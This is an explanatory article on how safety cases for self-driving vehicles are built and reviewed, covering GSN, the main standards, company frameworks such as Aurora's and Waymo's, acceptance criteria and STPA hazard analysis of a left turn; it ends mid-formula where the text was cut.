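# How safety cases for self-driving vehicles are built, reviewed and updated

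## What a safety case for a driverless vehicle is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that operate driverless cars write one before removing the human driver, and they base that decision on it. Regulators also want to see it, and a UN regulation of June 2026 requires one.

The term "safety case" came to the car industry from nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways and weapons, along with a vocabulary that differs from the one used for driverless vehicles.

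### The vehicle and its limits

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that passengers hail by phone. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the public could ride in them in 14 cities on 2 September 2026. One of these cars is the example here.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving the vehicle. The usual definitions come from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which the international standards body ISO and the engineers' association SAE International published in 2021. Under these definitions, driving includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. ISO's *Road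 vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) allows parts of an ADS to be outside the vehicle.

The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, and the robotaxi is at Level 4. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who acts when something goes wrong. At Level 3 a person in the vehicle has to stay ready to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking them to. At Level 4 the ADS handles its own failures. It must be able to do this throughout its stated limits, so a car that can park itself on a hard shoulder but needs its user where there is none is still Level 3. The levels describe the role that the designers gave the system, not how well it performs, so a Level 4 label is not evidence of safety.

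Handling a failure means reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. One example from ISO and SAE International is a car that suffers a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. Stopping in the lane can also count, so the remaining risk varies. A robotaxi that stops halfway through a turn is stable and stopped, but it is also in the path of oncoming traffic. Its developer therefore has to address where the vehicle stops as well as whether it can stop.

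The stated limits are the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes the ODD of a Level 5 system as unlimited. In a statement for California dated 14 August 2026, Waymo (2026) included freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways in its ODD, at every speed limit and in all rain and fog, but excluded driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely. An ODD can change. Waymo told California's utilities commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025.

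A car in San Francisco may never reach that snow limit, but if Waymo sets the same limit in Denver, its cars there will reach it every winter. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside such a boundary, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A car that drives well on wet roads and tolerably in light snow still fails if it cannot detect when light snow has turned into widespread accumulation. A developer who cannot show all this can narrow the ODD until the evidence supports the claim, for instance by dropping a difficult junction from the map.

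### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is the statement to be shown true. Evidence is the analyses, tests and records that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that links the two. The argument distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test reports, though people outside the field tend to expect only evidence.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as one kind of assurance case. An assurance case can argue for any property of a system, such as security, and a safety case argues for safety. For road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's current moral standards. The developer doesn't have to show that the car will never hurt anyone, but does have to say how much risk remains and why people should accept it, which engineering can only partly answer.

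ISO's published definition requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", while UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) uses "comprehensive" instead of "comprehensible". Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict, since every hazard that an author adds makes the case more complete and harder to follow.

The following example is a small safety case for a single manoeuvre, turning across oncoming traffic that has right of way and is not stopped by a signal. This is an unprotected left turn in the United States and a right turn in Britain.

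- Claim: within its ODD, the robotaxi turns across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk.
- Argument: the turn goes wrong if the ADS misses an oncoming vehicle, or if it sees the vehicle and misjudges the gap; if both are rare enough, the claim holds.
- Evidence on missed vehicles: test records of how far away the ADS detects oncoming vehicles, by day, at night and in rain.
- Evidence on misjudged gaps: results of simulated and test-track turns in front of vehicles approaching at a range of speeds.

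A real case has the same parts, but many more of each. It also has to define "rare enough" with an acceptance criterion, a threshold that the developer fixes before seeing the results.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Long prose tends to make the steps of an argument hard to follow, so many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree of shapes containing text, using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Loba and colleagues describe GSN as a suitable compromise because writers can still write freely inside each shape, and the hierarchy keeps a large argument manageable.

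In GSN, the top claim of the miniature safety case is a goal, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram below it, states how the author divides the goal, in this case by the two ways the turn can go wrong. The two smaller goals are that the ADS detects oncoming vehicles in time and that it enters only gaps long enough to complete the turn. Each is supported by a solution, drawn as a circle, which in GSN means a reference to a piece of evidence, such as the detection records or the track results.

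Two more shapes attach at the side. Context, in a box with rounded ends, defines the terms in a goal. The top goal of the miniature needs at least two context boxes, one pointing to the ODD and one to the definition of unreasonable risk. An assumption, in an oval marked with an A, is a statement the author relies on without supporting it in the argument.

Suppose the miniature safety case includes the assumption that oncoming drivers roughly keep to a 35 mph limit. A car 100 metres away takes about 6.4 seconds to arrive at that speed, but only 3.2 seconds at 70 mph. If the robotaxi needs four seconds to clear the junction, the gap is comfortable at 35 mph but leads to a collision at 70. Assumptions like this one deserve more attention than their place in an oval at the edge of the page suggests.

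The miniature safety case also leaves out pedestrians. A car that turns across traffic enters a side street, where people may be crossing on foot. Neither of the smaller goals mentions them, so every test could succeed and the top claim could still be false. The case needs a separate argument that the vehicle does not hit pedestrians. This omission is an example of a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Looking for defeaters is a large part of reviewing a safety case.

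Loba and colleagues use "safety case" to mean the argument together with the documents it refers to, so a GSN diagram alone is not the safety case. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York made a similar point in 2007, comparing the diagram to Magritte's painting of a pipe.

### Where safety cases came from, and why driverless cars need them

British regulation did the most to spread the idea. Operators of nuclear sites must produce safety cases as a condition of their licences. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations made in 1992 required them. Railway regulations followed in 1994. The Ministry of Defence also required safety cases in Defence Standard 00-56, and the vehicle standards now repeat its definition almost word for word. In each industry,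 the regulator prescribed less of the design and instead required the operator, who knows the plant best, to argue that it is safe.

Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s because they found existing ways of setting out arguments awkward for safety. Kelly turned it into a method in his 1998 doctoral thesis, and a group of users from industry and universities published a common standard for it in 2011.

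Safety cases have a mixed record. In his 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave warned that an author who starts from the goal "this aircraft is acceptably safe" may simply gather support for a conclusion they have already assumed. He also complained that consultants' charts were yards long and had become an end in themselves. A driverless car company faces the same temptation, because it starts from a similar goal and has a commercial interest in reaching it.

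Safety cases are used for driverless vehicles because fixed tests don't cover the driver's part in safety. Such tests have sufficed for conventional cars for decades. A regulator can check that brakes stop a car from a given speed within a given distance, and rely on a licensed driver to notice a child at the kerb, judge gaps and compensate for the car's mistakes. There is no agreed test that an ADS could pass to show that it is safe without that driver. Any fixed course would sample only a few situations, and a developer could tune the system to them.

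Loba and colleagues call public roads an open context, meaning an environment too complex, unpredictable and changeable to specify completely at design time. Gaps in knowledge leave the requirements incomplete, which makes the tests incomplete too. Because development can reduce the resulting risk but not remove it, they conclude that a manufacturer needs a coherent argument about the remaining risk and about whether its assumptions still hold on the road. Collecting the paperwork from each stage of development is no longer enough to release the vehicle.

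Driverless vehicles also use learned components. To detect pedestrians, engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can read the detector's rules and compare them with a specification. The detector's behaviour is also probabilistic, and it may find a pedestrian in one frame but miss the same person in the next. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) lists this probabilistic behaviour among the main safety challenges.

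In the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, set out the claims that a developer must support. These are that it understands the ODD well enough to specify safe behaviour there, that it has identified the hazards (the conditions or behaviours of the vehicle that could lead to harm), and that the design can meet its safety targets. Every case for a driverless vehicle also needs a claim about situations that nobody has thought of. This is the weakest kind of claim in the case, because no test can address those situations directly. The developer has to argue that resilient design, validation and monitoring in the field have made harm from them less likely.

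### The main standards

Four documents shape most of this work, though none of them certifies a car as safe. They divide the problem partly by the cause of the harm, but a single event, such as a robotaxi failing to brake for someone crossing the road, can fall under all four.

If a vehicle fails to brake because a circuit broke or a program crashed, the relevant standard is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a series that covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, set a safety goal for each, and then apply the measures in the series against random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. The series already calls for a safety case, but only about malfunctions. Its main limitation for driverless cars is that it assumes the function would be safe if everything worked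 as intended. The second edition, from 2018, is still current. A third is being developed, and its vocabulary part was a working draft in March 2026.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough. For example, a detector may fail to recognise a person in a dark coat even though the cameras work and the software runs as written. The fault may lie in the specification, if nobody required the car to cope with some situation, or in performance, if the system falls short of the specification. ISO's examples include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, poor tolerance of variations in sensor input, and decisions that other people on the road do not expect. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such weaknesses and evaluate the remaining risk in both known and unknown scenarios. A separate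 standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on the vehicle's computers. The first edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, extended the scope to every level of automation. It remains in force, though ISO registered a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

Mudunuri and colleagues judge these two standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and turn to UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 for what is missing.

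UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without human supervision has to address, including any infrastructure, maintenance or support service that safety depends on. For the pedestrian in the dark coat, an assessor would ask whether the case deals with people whom the detector tends to miss, but would not prescribe a detection rate. Much of the text consists of lists of prompts, which UL expects design teams to extend. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so conforming to them may not be enough to show that a vehicle is safe. A company that claims to conform may have assessed itself, because UL Standards & Engagement accepts both self-assessment and independent assessment. Loba and colleagues add that UL 4600 contains neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. The standard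 first appeared in 2020, and its latest edition, the third, added driverless trucks in March 2023.

ISO/TS 5083 comes closest to a manual for the whole job. It covers Levels 3 and 4, from the safety strategy through design, verification (checking the system against its requirements) and validation (checking that the result is safe enough in use) to monitoring after launch, and has an annex on artificial intelligence. The developer of the robotaxi would find guidance in it on setting a criterion for collisions with pedestrians and showing that the car meets it. ISO published this first edition in April 2025 to replace a 2020 technical report, and had marked it for revision by December 2025. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before it was published, including those in robotaxis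 that were already carrying passengers. Its worked examples of risk criteria are in an informative annex, which is not binding, so the developer still has to choose the threshold and defend it.

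## How the argument runs from the top claim to the evidence

No single test can support a claim as broad as "this vehicle is acceptably safe". A safety case therefore divides it into smaller claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough for a test record or an analysis to settle. The standards leave the first division to the developer, and companies and researchers have published several frameworks for making it. A framework is a template of claims that a case might need, and whoever writes the case picks the ones that apply.

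### Ways of dividing the top claim

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the upper levels of its framework. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- Proficient (G1): the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe (G2): it is acceptably safe when something in it fails.
- Continuously improving (G3): the company evaluates and corrects every safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
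- Resilient (G4): the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy (G5): the enterprise is trustworthy.

G1, G2 and G4 cover the vehicle's behaviour in different circumstances, and the other two claims concern the company. For example, if a truck misjudges a gap in traffic, the mistake falls under G1 when all the sensors are working and under G2 when a failed radar caused it.

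In *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (2023), Beuse and Lieu describe how their employer, Aurora, tailors this framework. The case for road tests with a human operator on board includes claims about hiring, training and certifying operators. The driverless case omits these claims and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition after a fault. Aurora had to write the claims about test operators itself because UL 4600 does not cover supervised road testing.

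Waymo divides the top claim by the source of the harm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by the position of the sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to other people on the road. In-service operational hazards come from running the fleet, such as a malicious person getting into a vehicle.

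These layers overlap, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge, and a remedy in one can reduce a hazard in another. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from the robotaxi, engineers can move a sensor or make the robotaxi slow down wherever its view is blocked. Waymo sets out its claims in tables of ordinary prose instead of a GSN diagram.

The University of York's guidance on the *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (2022), known as SACE, has eight stages that follow the order of the engineering work, and each produces part of the argument. For the turn across traffic, a developer would first describe the junctions and their traffic, then identify the scenarios in which the turn becomes hazardous. The third stage is to define a safe way of operating, such as waiting for a gap of a certain length, and the fourth is to derive safety requirements from it. The remaining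 stages cover the design, the management of hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Loba and colleagues point out that the top claim in SACE covers the system's whole operational life, so a case that was sound at launch can fail later.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) presents a general template from the consultancy Edge Case Research. The top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain (ODD). Three pillars support this claim. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right" covers the vehicle's design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road.

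The engineering pillar uses quantitative fault trees, which are diagrams that show how causes combine to produce a hazard and how often each cause is expected to occur. Suppose a developer allows one turn in ten million to put the robotaxi in the path of a vehicle that cannot stop. Either a missed vehicle or a misjudged gap is enough to cause this, and because these causes are rare and separate, their rates add up. The developer might therefore allow four missed vehicles and six misjudged gaps per hundred million turns. If road data showed nine missed vehicles per hundred million turns, the argument would need revising even if nobody had crashed. The operating pillar covers checking these rates in service.

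Wagner and Carlan map the other frameworks onto their own. They place Aurora's proficient, fail-safe and resilient claims under engineering, continuous improvement under operation, and trustworthiness under "Live It Right". Waymo's layers fit under engineering and operation, while Waymo covers its own conduct through its governance rules and safety management system. Much of the difference between the frameworks is therefore in grouping. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they have common origins. Wagner and Carlan report that Aurora adopted its framework from Uber's self-driving unit, and that a team at Edge Case Research had reviewed it at Uber.

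### One branch, followed downwards

Aurora numbers its claims, so a reader can follow a branch by its digits. G5 is the claim that the enterprise is trustworthy. Beuse and Lieu quote a claim from that branch, G5.1.1.1.3, which is five steps below the top claim. Under this claim, Aurora keeps reviewing the industry's current standards and best practices and records how it adheres to them.

The evidence for this claim might include a procedure for finding new standards, a library of the standards Aurora has identified, and documents describing how the company conforms to them. Beuse and Lieu would also expect evidence under G1 that traces the standards to requirements on the vehicle. Without that link, the standards in the library might have no effect on the truck.

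The claim deliberately names no standard. Beuse and Lieu argue that this lets Aurora retire an outdated standard without rewriting the argument, and that choosing the standards is part of what the claim covers. The omission also means that an outsider cannot tell from the claim whether Aurora has followed any particular standard.

The branch for pedestrians starts at G1. In Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), hazard analysis leads to safety requirements, and engineers verify the vehicle's capabilities against them. The report lists eleven driving competencies, including handling vulnerable road users, meaning people not enclosed by a vehicle. Aurora classifies pedestrians by posture (standing, crouching or lying) and by position (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder, or in the lane). Its trucks rarely meet people lying in the road, so it collects data on such cases at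 a test track. This account describes the kind of evidence that exists but gives no required detection distance or pass rate.

PlusAI, another developer of driverless trucks, has published the top three levels of its framework. The top claim is that its system is "engineered, tested, and validated to meet best practice standards for public road deployment". This is a weaker claim than Aurora's, because a truck could meet every current standard and still be unsafe in a way that no standard covers. Five pillars, named Understand, Design, Develop, Prove and Deploy, support PlusAI's top claim. The detailed claims and their evidence are below the published levels.

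A post by PlusAI (2026) gives an example of the lowest level of such an argument. "Prevent unintended braking" is too vague for an engineer to build or test, so PlusAI turns it into a requirement that the perception software distinguish light, harmless debris from physical obstacles. The company can then design simulations and choose training examples for that task. The requirement still needs a numerical limit on how often the software may be wrong. It also needs to be paired with a requirement to brake for real obstacles, because software that dismisses more objects as debris will reduce unintended braking but may also fail to brake for a person lying in the road.

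The confidential part is mostly the evidence and the thresholds. Aurora's safety case has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, but Loba and colleagues note that its public diagram contains no evidence for the claims. Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of their argument but withheld the templates for the documents that support it. Beuse and Lieu believe that every company should share its safety case openly. But so far, outsiders can look for a missing branch near the top of these arguments but cannot check whether the test results at the bottom are sound.

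### Structuring the argument by requirements

Loba and colleagues object that existing GSN frameworks for automated vehicles give no traceable reason for their structure, so a reader can't tell why a framework has the branches it does. Their 2025 proposal begins with ten requirements for the argument, eight drawn from the literature and two from their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments. They then derived a structure that satisfies all ten.

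The core of the safety case is a risk argument, which explains how the developer has reduced risk. It has two parts. The product argument covers what the vehicle can do, including how the developer manages every identified hazard. The process argument covers whether the organisation can develop such a vehicle, including its safety culture and its work after launch. Two further arguments support the process argument: a compliance argument, which covers laws, and a conformance argument, which covers the standards that the developer has to select and justify.

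The risk argument needs an accompanying confidence argument that gives reasons to trust each of its steps. For the turn across traffic, the risk argument includes the claim that the ADS detected every oncoming vehicle in 10,000 track runs, while the claim that those runs resemble real junctions closely enough belongs in the confidence argument. Keeping the two arguments separate makes it harder to overlook a doubtful assumption when a test includes many runs.

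The two requirements from experience are meant for outside assessors, who lack knowledge that the company's engineers take for granted. A contextualisation argument explains the system, its ODD and the company's terminology. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from MISRA, the British motor industry's software reliability body, has a similar purpose and identifies matters that may require assumptions in a safety case. A soundness argument explains how the case's authors dealt with uncertainty in their reasoning, for example by looking for defeaters or commissioning independent reviews.

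The proposal makes omissions easier to find because an assessor can check the argument against ten requirements. Loba and colleagues applied it in a project on driverless trucks, which shows that the structure is usable. They did not test whether arguments built this way contain fewer errors, and they accept that any such structure is partly subjective.

### What counts as safe enough

The product branch ends in acceptance criteria, however the author divides the argument. ISO 21448 distinguishes these criteria from validation targets, the values a developer uses to argue that the criteria are met. One criterion might be that the robotaxi injures fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. The validation target might then be a maximum number of injuries over a set number of test miles.

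The top claim is usually absence of unreasonable risk, which does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. *Risk Management Core* (Salem et al., 2023) uses "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, and acceptance criteria define where unreasonable risk begins. A developer who makes this claim therefore has to choose those criteria.

One candidate is a positive risk balance, which means that the automated vehicle causes less harm than human drivers would. This is easy to explain, but how strict it is depends on which drivers the vehicle is compared with. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it is easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver. The comparison should also account for where the vehicle drives, since a robotaxi that avoids icy roads should not get credit for crashes that humans have on ice. *A Review of Conceptualizations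 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte et al., 2025) found that both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rules tie their criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD).

A positive risk balance is also hard to demonstrate before launch, when the developer has few driverless miles and serious injuries are rare. Wagner and Carlan respond with a "positive trust balance". The developer uses validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture to form a reasoned expectation of low risk, then checks that expectation on the road. They openly acknowledge the missing data, but under this approach the decision to launch depends on a judgement about the developer as well as a measured result.

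British safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Wagner and Carlan note that Zenzic argues for ALARP in its British framework for trials of automated vehicles.

The two criteria can give different answers. Suppose a robotaxi crashes half as often as human drivers when it turns across traffic, and a 30-second detour would avoid the worst junction in the city. The car has a positive risk balance without the detour, but under ALARP its developer would have to add the detour or explain why the delay outweighs the benefit. ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so engineers often combine it with one. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that tolerability criteria often include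 a level at which a hazard may be accepted provided its risk is ALARP.

Loba and colleagues also separate criteria by scope. A global criterion applies to the fleet's overall statistics, and a scenario-based criterion applies to a particular kind of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. A developer has to define both kinds and show that the vehicle meets them and continues to meet them after launch. According to Loba and colleagues, how the two kinds connect is still an open problem.

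### Waymo's twelve criteria and the release decision

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how a company applies such criteria. It lists twelve that Waymo uses when it considers releasing new software, entering a new area or changing the vehicle. The same twelve form the branches of Waymo's safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
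|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have examined the hazards in all three layers and reduced each risk that exceeds its target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, against a reference model of driving behaviour |
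| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores in scenario tests, and performance against targets for the most important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
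| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug found on the road or in simulation |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether the company resolves them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service, and whether the company acts on them |

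Some of these criteria measure driving, and others measure whether the company has completed a process properly. One benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, which is a harder standard than the average motorist. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use, then agree on minimum benchmarks.

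At Waymo, the owner of each method writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides on the release. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation.

Combining the twelve results is a qualitative judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into one number. No criterion formally takes precedence over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked whole releases in the past. The 2023 paper sounds stricter, stating that a missed target delays approval and triggers immediate action, but release is still possible if the delay ends in a judgement.

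The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the ODD, introducing the software gradually, limiting the fleet's mileage or allowing more miles in one city than another. If Waymo predicted two injuries per million miles, a limit of five million miles would keep the expected number of injuries to ten. A mileage limit reduces the total harm if the prediction is wrong, but it doesn't change the risk to a pedestrian each time they encounter one of the cars.

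### Can a better average hide unacceptable risk?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has long argued that "safer than human drivers on average" is not enough. Total injuries can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers injure 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians over a certain distance, and robotaxis injure 50 occupants and 20 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries have fallen by 30 per cent, but injuries to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in a robotaxi, have doubled.

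Koopman is also concerned about careless driving in particular cases. A human driver who turns across the path of a motorcyclist without looking is accountable for the crash, no matter how many years they had driven carefully. He argues that a company should not be able to use good fleet statistics to excuse the same conduct by its computer driver.

Waymo accepts part of this. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aggregate measures, used alone, may miss risks that show up only in single scenarios. In 2025 they called the choice between statistics and good conduct in individual events a false one, because Waymo uses both. On this view, the twelve criteria together should reveal risks that an average would hide.

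The reply is somewhat convincing for pedestrians. Collision avoidance tests group conflicts with vulnerable road users separately from conflicts with vehicles, and each group has its own minimum score. Good results against cars therefore cannot make up for poor results against pedestrians in that criterion. The criterion for vulnerable road users also combines the relevant events from all twelve assessments, so Waymo's analysts should notice a shift like the one in the example.

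Greater risk to pedestrians could still go unnoticed because the category also includes cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Unless the analysts separate these groups, an improvement for motorcyclists could offset a worse result for pedestrians. The assessment is also qualitative, its targets vary with the context, and the paper does not commit Waymo to keeping the pedestrian injury rate below the rate for human drivers. One principle in HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) is to make road transport safe for all road users. That principle is a reason not to shift risk onto pedestrians, but it cannot be used to stop a release without a separate limit for each group.

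The turn across traffic exposes a different gap, because Waymo's collision avoidance criterion covers conflicts that someone else starts, and a robotaxi that turns in front of an oncoming car starts the conflict itself. That case is covered mainly by the criterion on road rules and the one on high severity, which applies whether the robotaxi or another road user starts the conflict. Waymo measures compliance with road rules partly as a rate per mile or per encounter, so it could meet the target despite a small number of failures to give way. The best safeguard against careless driving is probably the criterion on bugs, under which Waymo investigates each reported bug and assumes the worst plausible harm, but this works only if somebody has noticed and reported the failure.

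Waymo's reply therefore shows that its methods can detect both of Koopman's problems, but not that detecting them would prevent a release. The board could see a worse result for pedestrians, weigh it against eleven good results and approve the software. People outside the company could not tell whether this had happened, because the targets and results are private.

A stricter approach would make failure on some criteria enough for rejection, regardless of the other results. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* describes such a process, in which failing a prescriptive test ends the evaluation before anyone weighs the wider risk. A developer could apply this rule to known failures to give way, and set a separate limit on injuries to pedestrians.

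The limit on injuries would be hard to apply before launch. Pedestrian injuries are rare, so a developer would have to rely on predictions or hold back software that might reduce injuries overall. A veto on conduct is more practical because the developer can test in advance whether the car waits for an oncoming motorcyclist before turning, and refuse to release the software if it doesn't.

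## Hazard analysis of a turn across traffic

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a manoeuvre could cause harm, and for their causes. The developer breaks down the claim that a robotaxi turns across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk in its ODD into smaller claims that can be tested, one for each cause. The example is a left turn at traffic lights from a two-lane street with a 50 km/h limit. Oncoming cars have a green light at the same time, and a pedestrian crossing runs across the side street that the robotaxi enters.

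An unprotected left turn is hard because the vehicle has to keep clear of oncoming traffic, avoid people on the crossings and stay stable through the curve, all while obeying the signal and giving way. *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, by Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of the driverless truck developer Torc Robotics, describes 21 behaviours that an ADS needs on highways, in cities and at freight depots. It gives this turn the highest safety load of the 21. The ranking is based on engineering judgement, without crash data or a numerical score, and the paper calls its taxonomy illustrative.

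The specification of the turn is more useful than the ranking. The vehicle may start only if the signal permits it, the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough and nobody is on the crossing in its path. The turn ends when the vehicle is in the centre of its new lane and clear of the junction. The minimum gap is a symbol without a value, so each developer has to choose a value and increase it for poor visibility. The specification also has no rule for a vehicle that is already turning when one of the starting conditions stops being true.

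### From hazards to sub-claims

Scenario analysis starts with a normal turn and varies the conditions, such as the speed of the oncoming car, the weather and the number of pedestrians. Shinde and colleagues combine each behaviour with the parameters of the ODD, and each combination yields a family of test scenarios with its own pass criteria. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, so a developer has to sample them. The method leads directly to tests, but it covers only the conditions somebody thought to vary.

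Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start instead with the commands that control the vehicle and ask how each could be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure (what controls each part of the system, and what feedback it receives), identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that would cause them. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes STPA as suited to automated driving because it can find hazards that arise when no component has failed.

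STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the robotaxi's command to turn, they might produce these hazards:

| Problem with the command | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| Missing | The robotaxi enters the junction but never completes the turn, and is still there when cross traffic gets a green light |
| Given when it is unsafe | It turns in front of a car that it has not seen, or one that it wrongly expects to turn off |
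| Given at the wrong time | It chooses a long enough gap but sets off two seconds late |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops in the oncoming lane, or keeps going after a pedestrian steps onto the crossing |

Five sub-claims follow from these hazards, and each needs different evidence:

- The ADS sees oncoming vehicles far enough away. The evidence is detection distances for different vehicles, light and weather, with a survey of the view at each junction in the ODD.
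- It predicts what those vehicles will do. Engineers can compare its predictions with what drivers did in recorded traffic, especially drivers who slowed down or signalled.
- It accepts only sufficient gaps. This needs measurements of how long the robotaxi takes to clear the oncoming lane, including slow starts on wet roads, and results from simulated and track turns.
- It gives way to people on the exit crossing. Tests of pedestrian detection support this, along with track tests in which a dummy steps out late.
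- It recovers if a prediction fails. The developer needs tests in which the oncoming car speeds up, or goes straight on unexpectedly, after the robotaxi has started to turn.

*STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems* (Ejaz and Chikonde, 2022), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, applies the method to a Level 4 car making this turn at a junction without signals. Its control structure includes the road authority, manufacturers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The thesis identifies 11 unsafe control actions and 73 causes. Many causes are outside the vehicle, such as dirt on lane markings, trees that block the view, and pedestrians who cannot tell what a driverless car is about to do. A developer who tested only the ADS could miss these.

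The thesis's table of unsafe control actions also has no entry for a turn that stops too soon, although a robotaxi standing in the oncoming lane is one of the most obvious dangers of this turn. Using STPA is therefore weak evidence of a complete search unless a reviewer checks that the analysts considered all four kinds of error for every command.

STPA does not give the probability of any cause. Ejaz and Chikonde tried to rank the causes by how many chains of cause and effect passed through each one. The top cause, CF5, is poor planning of road maintenance in their text but poor design of the automation in their appendix. These would need different remedies from different organisations. The number of connections also doesn't measure how often a cause leads to a crash, and Ejaz and Chikonde recommend adding probabilities.

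### How far the car has to see

The robotaxi must see an oncoming vehicle early enough to clear its lane, with some time to spare, before it arrives. The required sight distance is:

d = v × (t_clear + t_margin)

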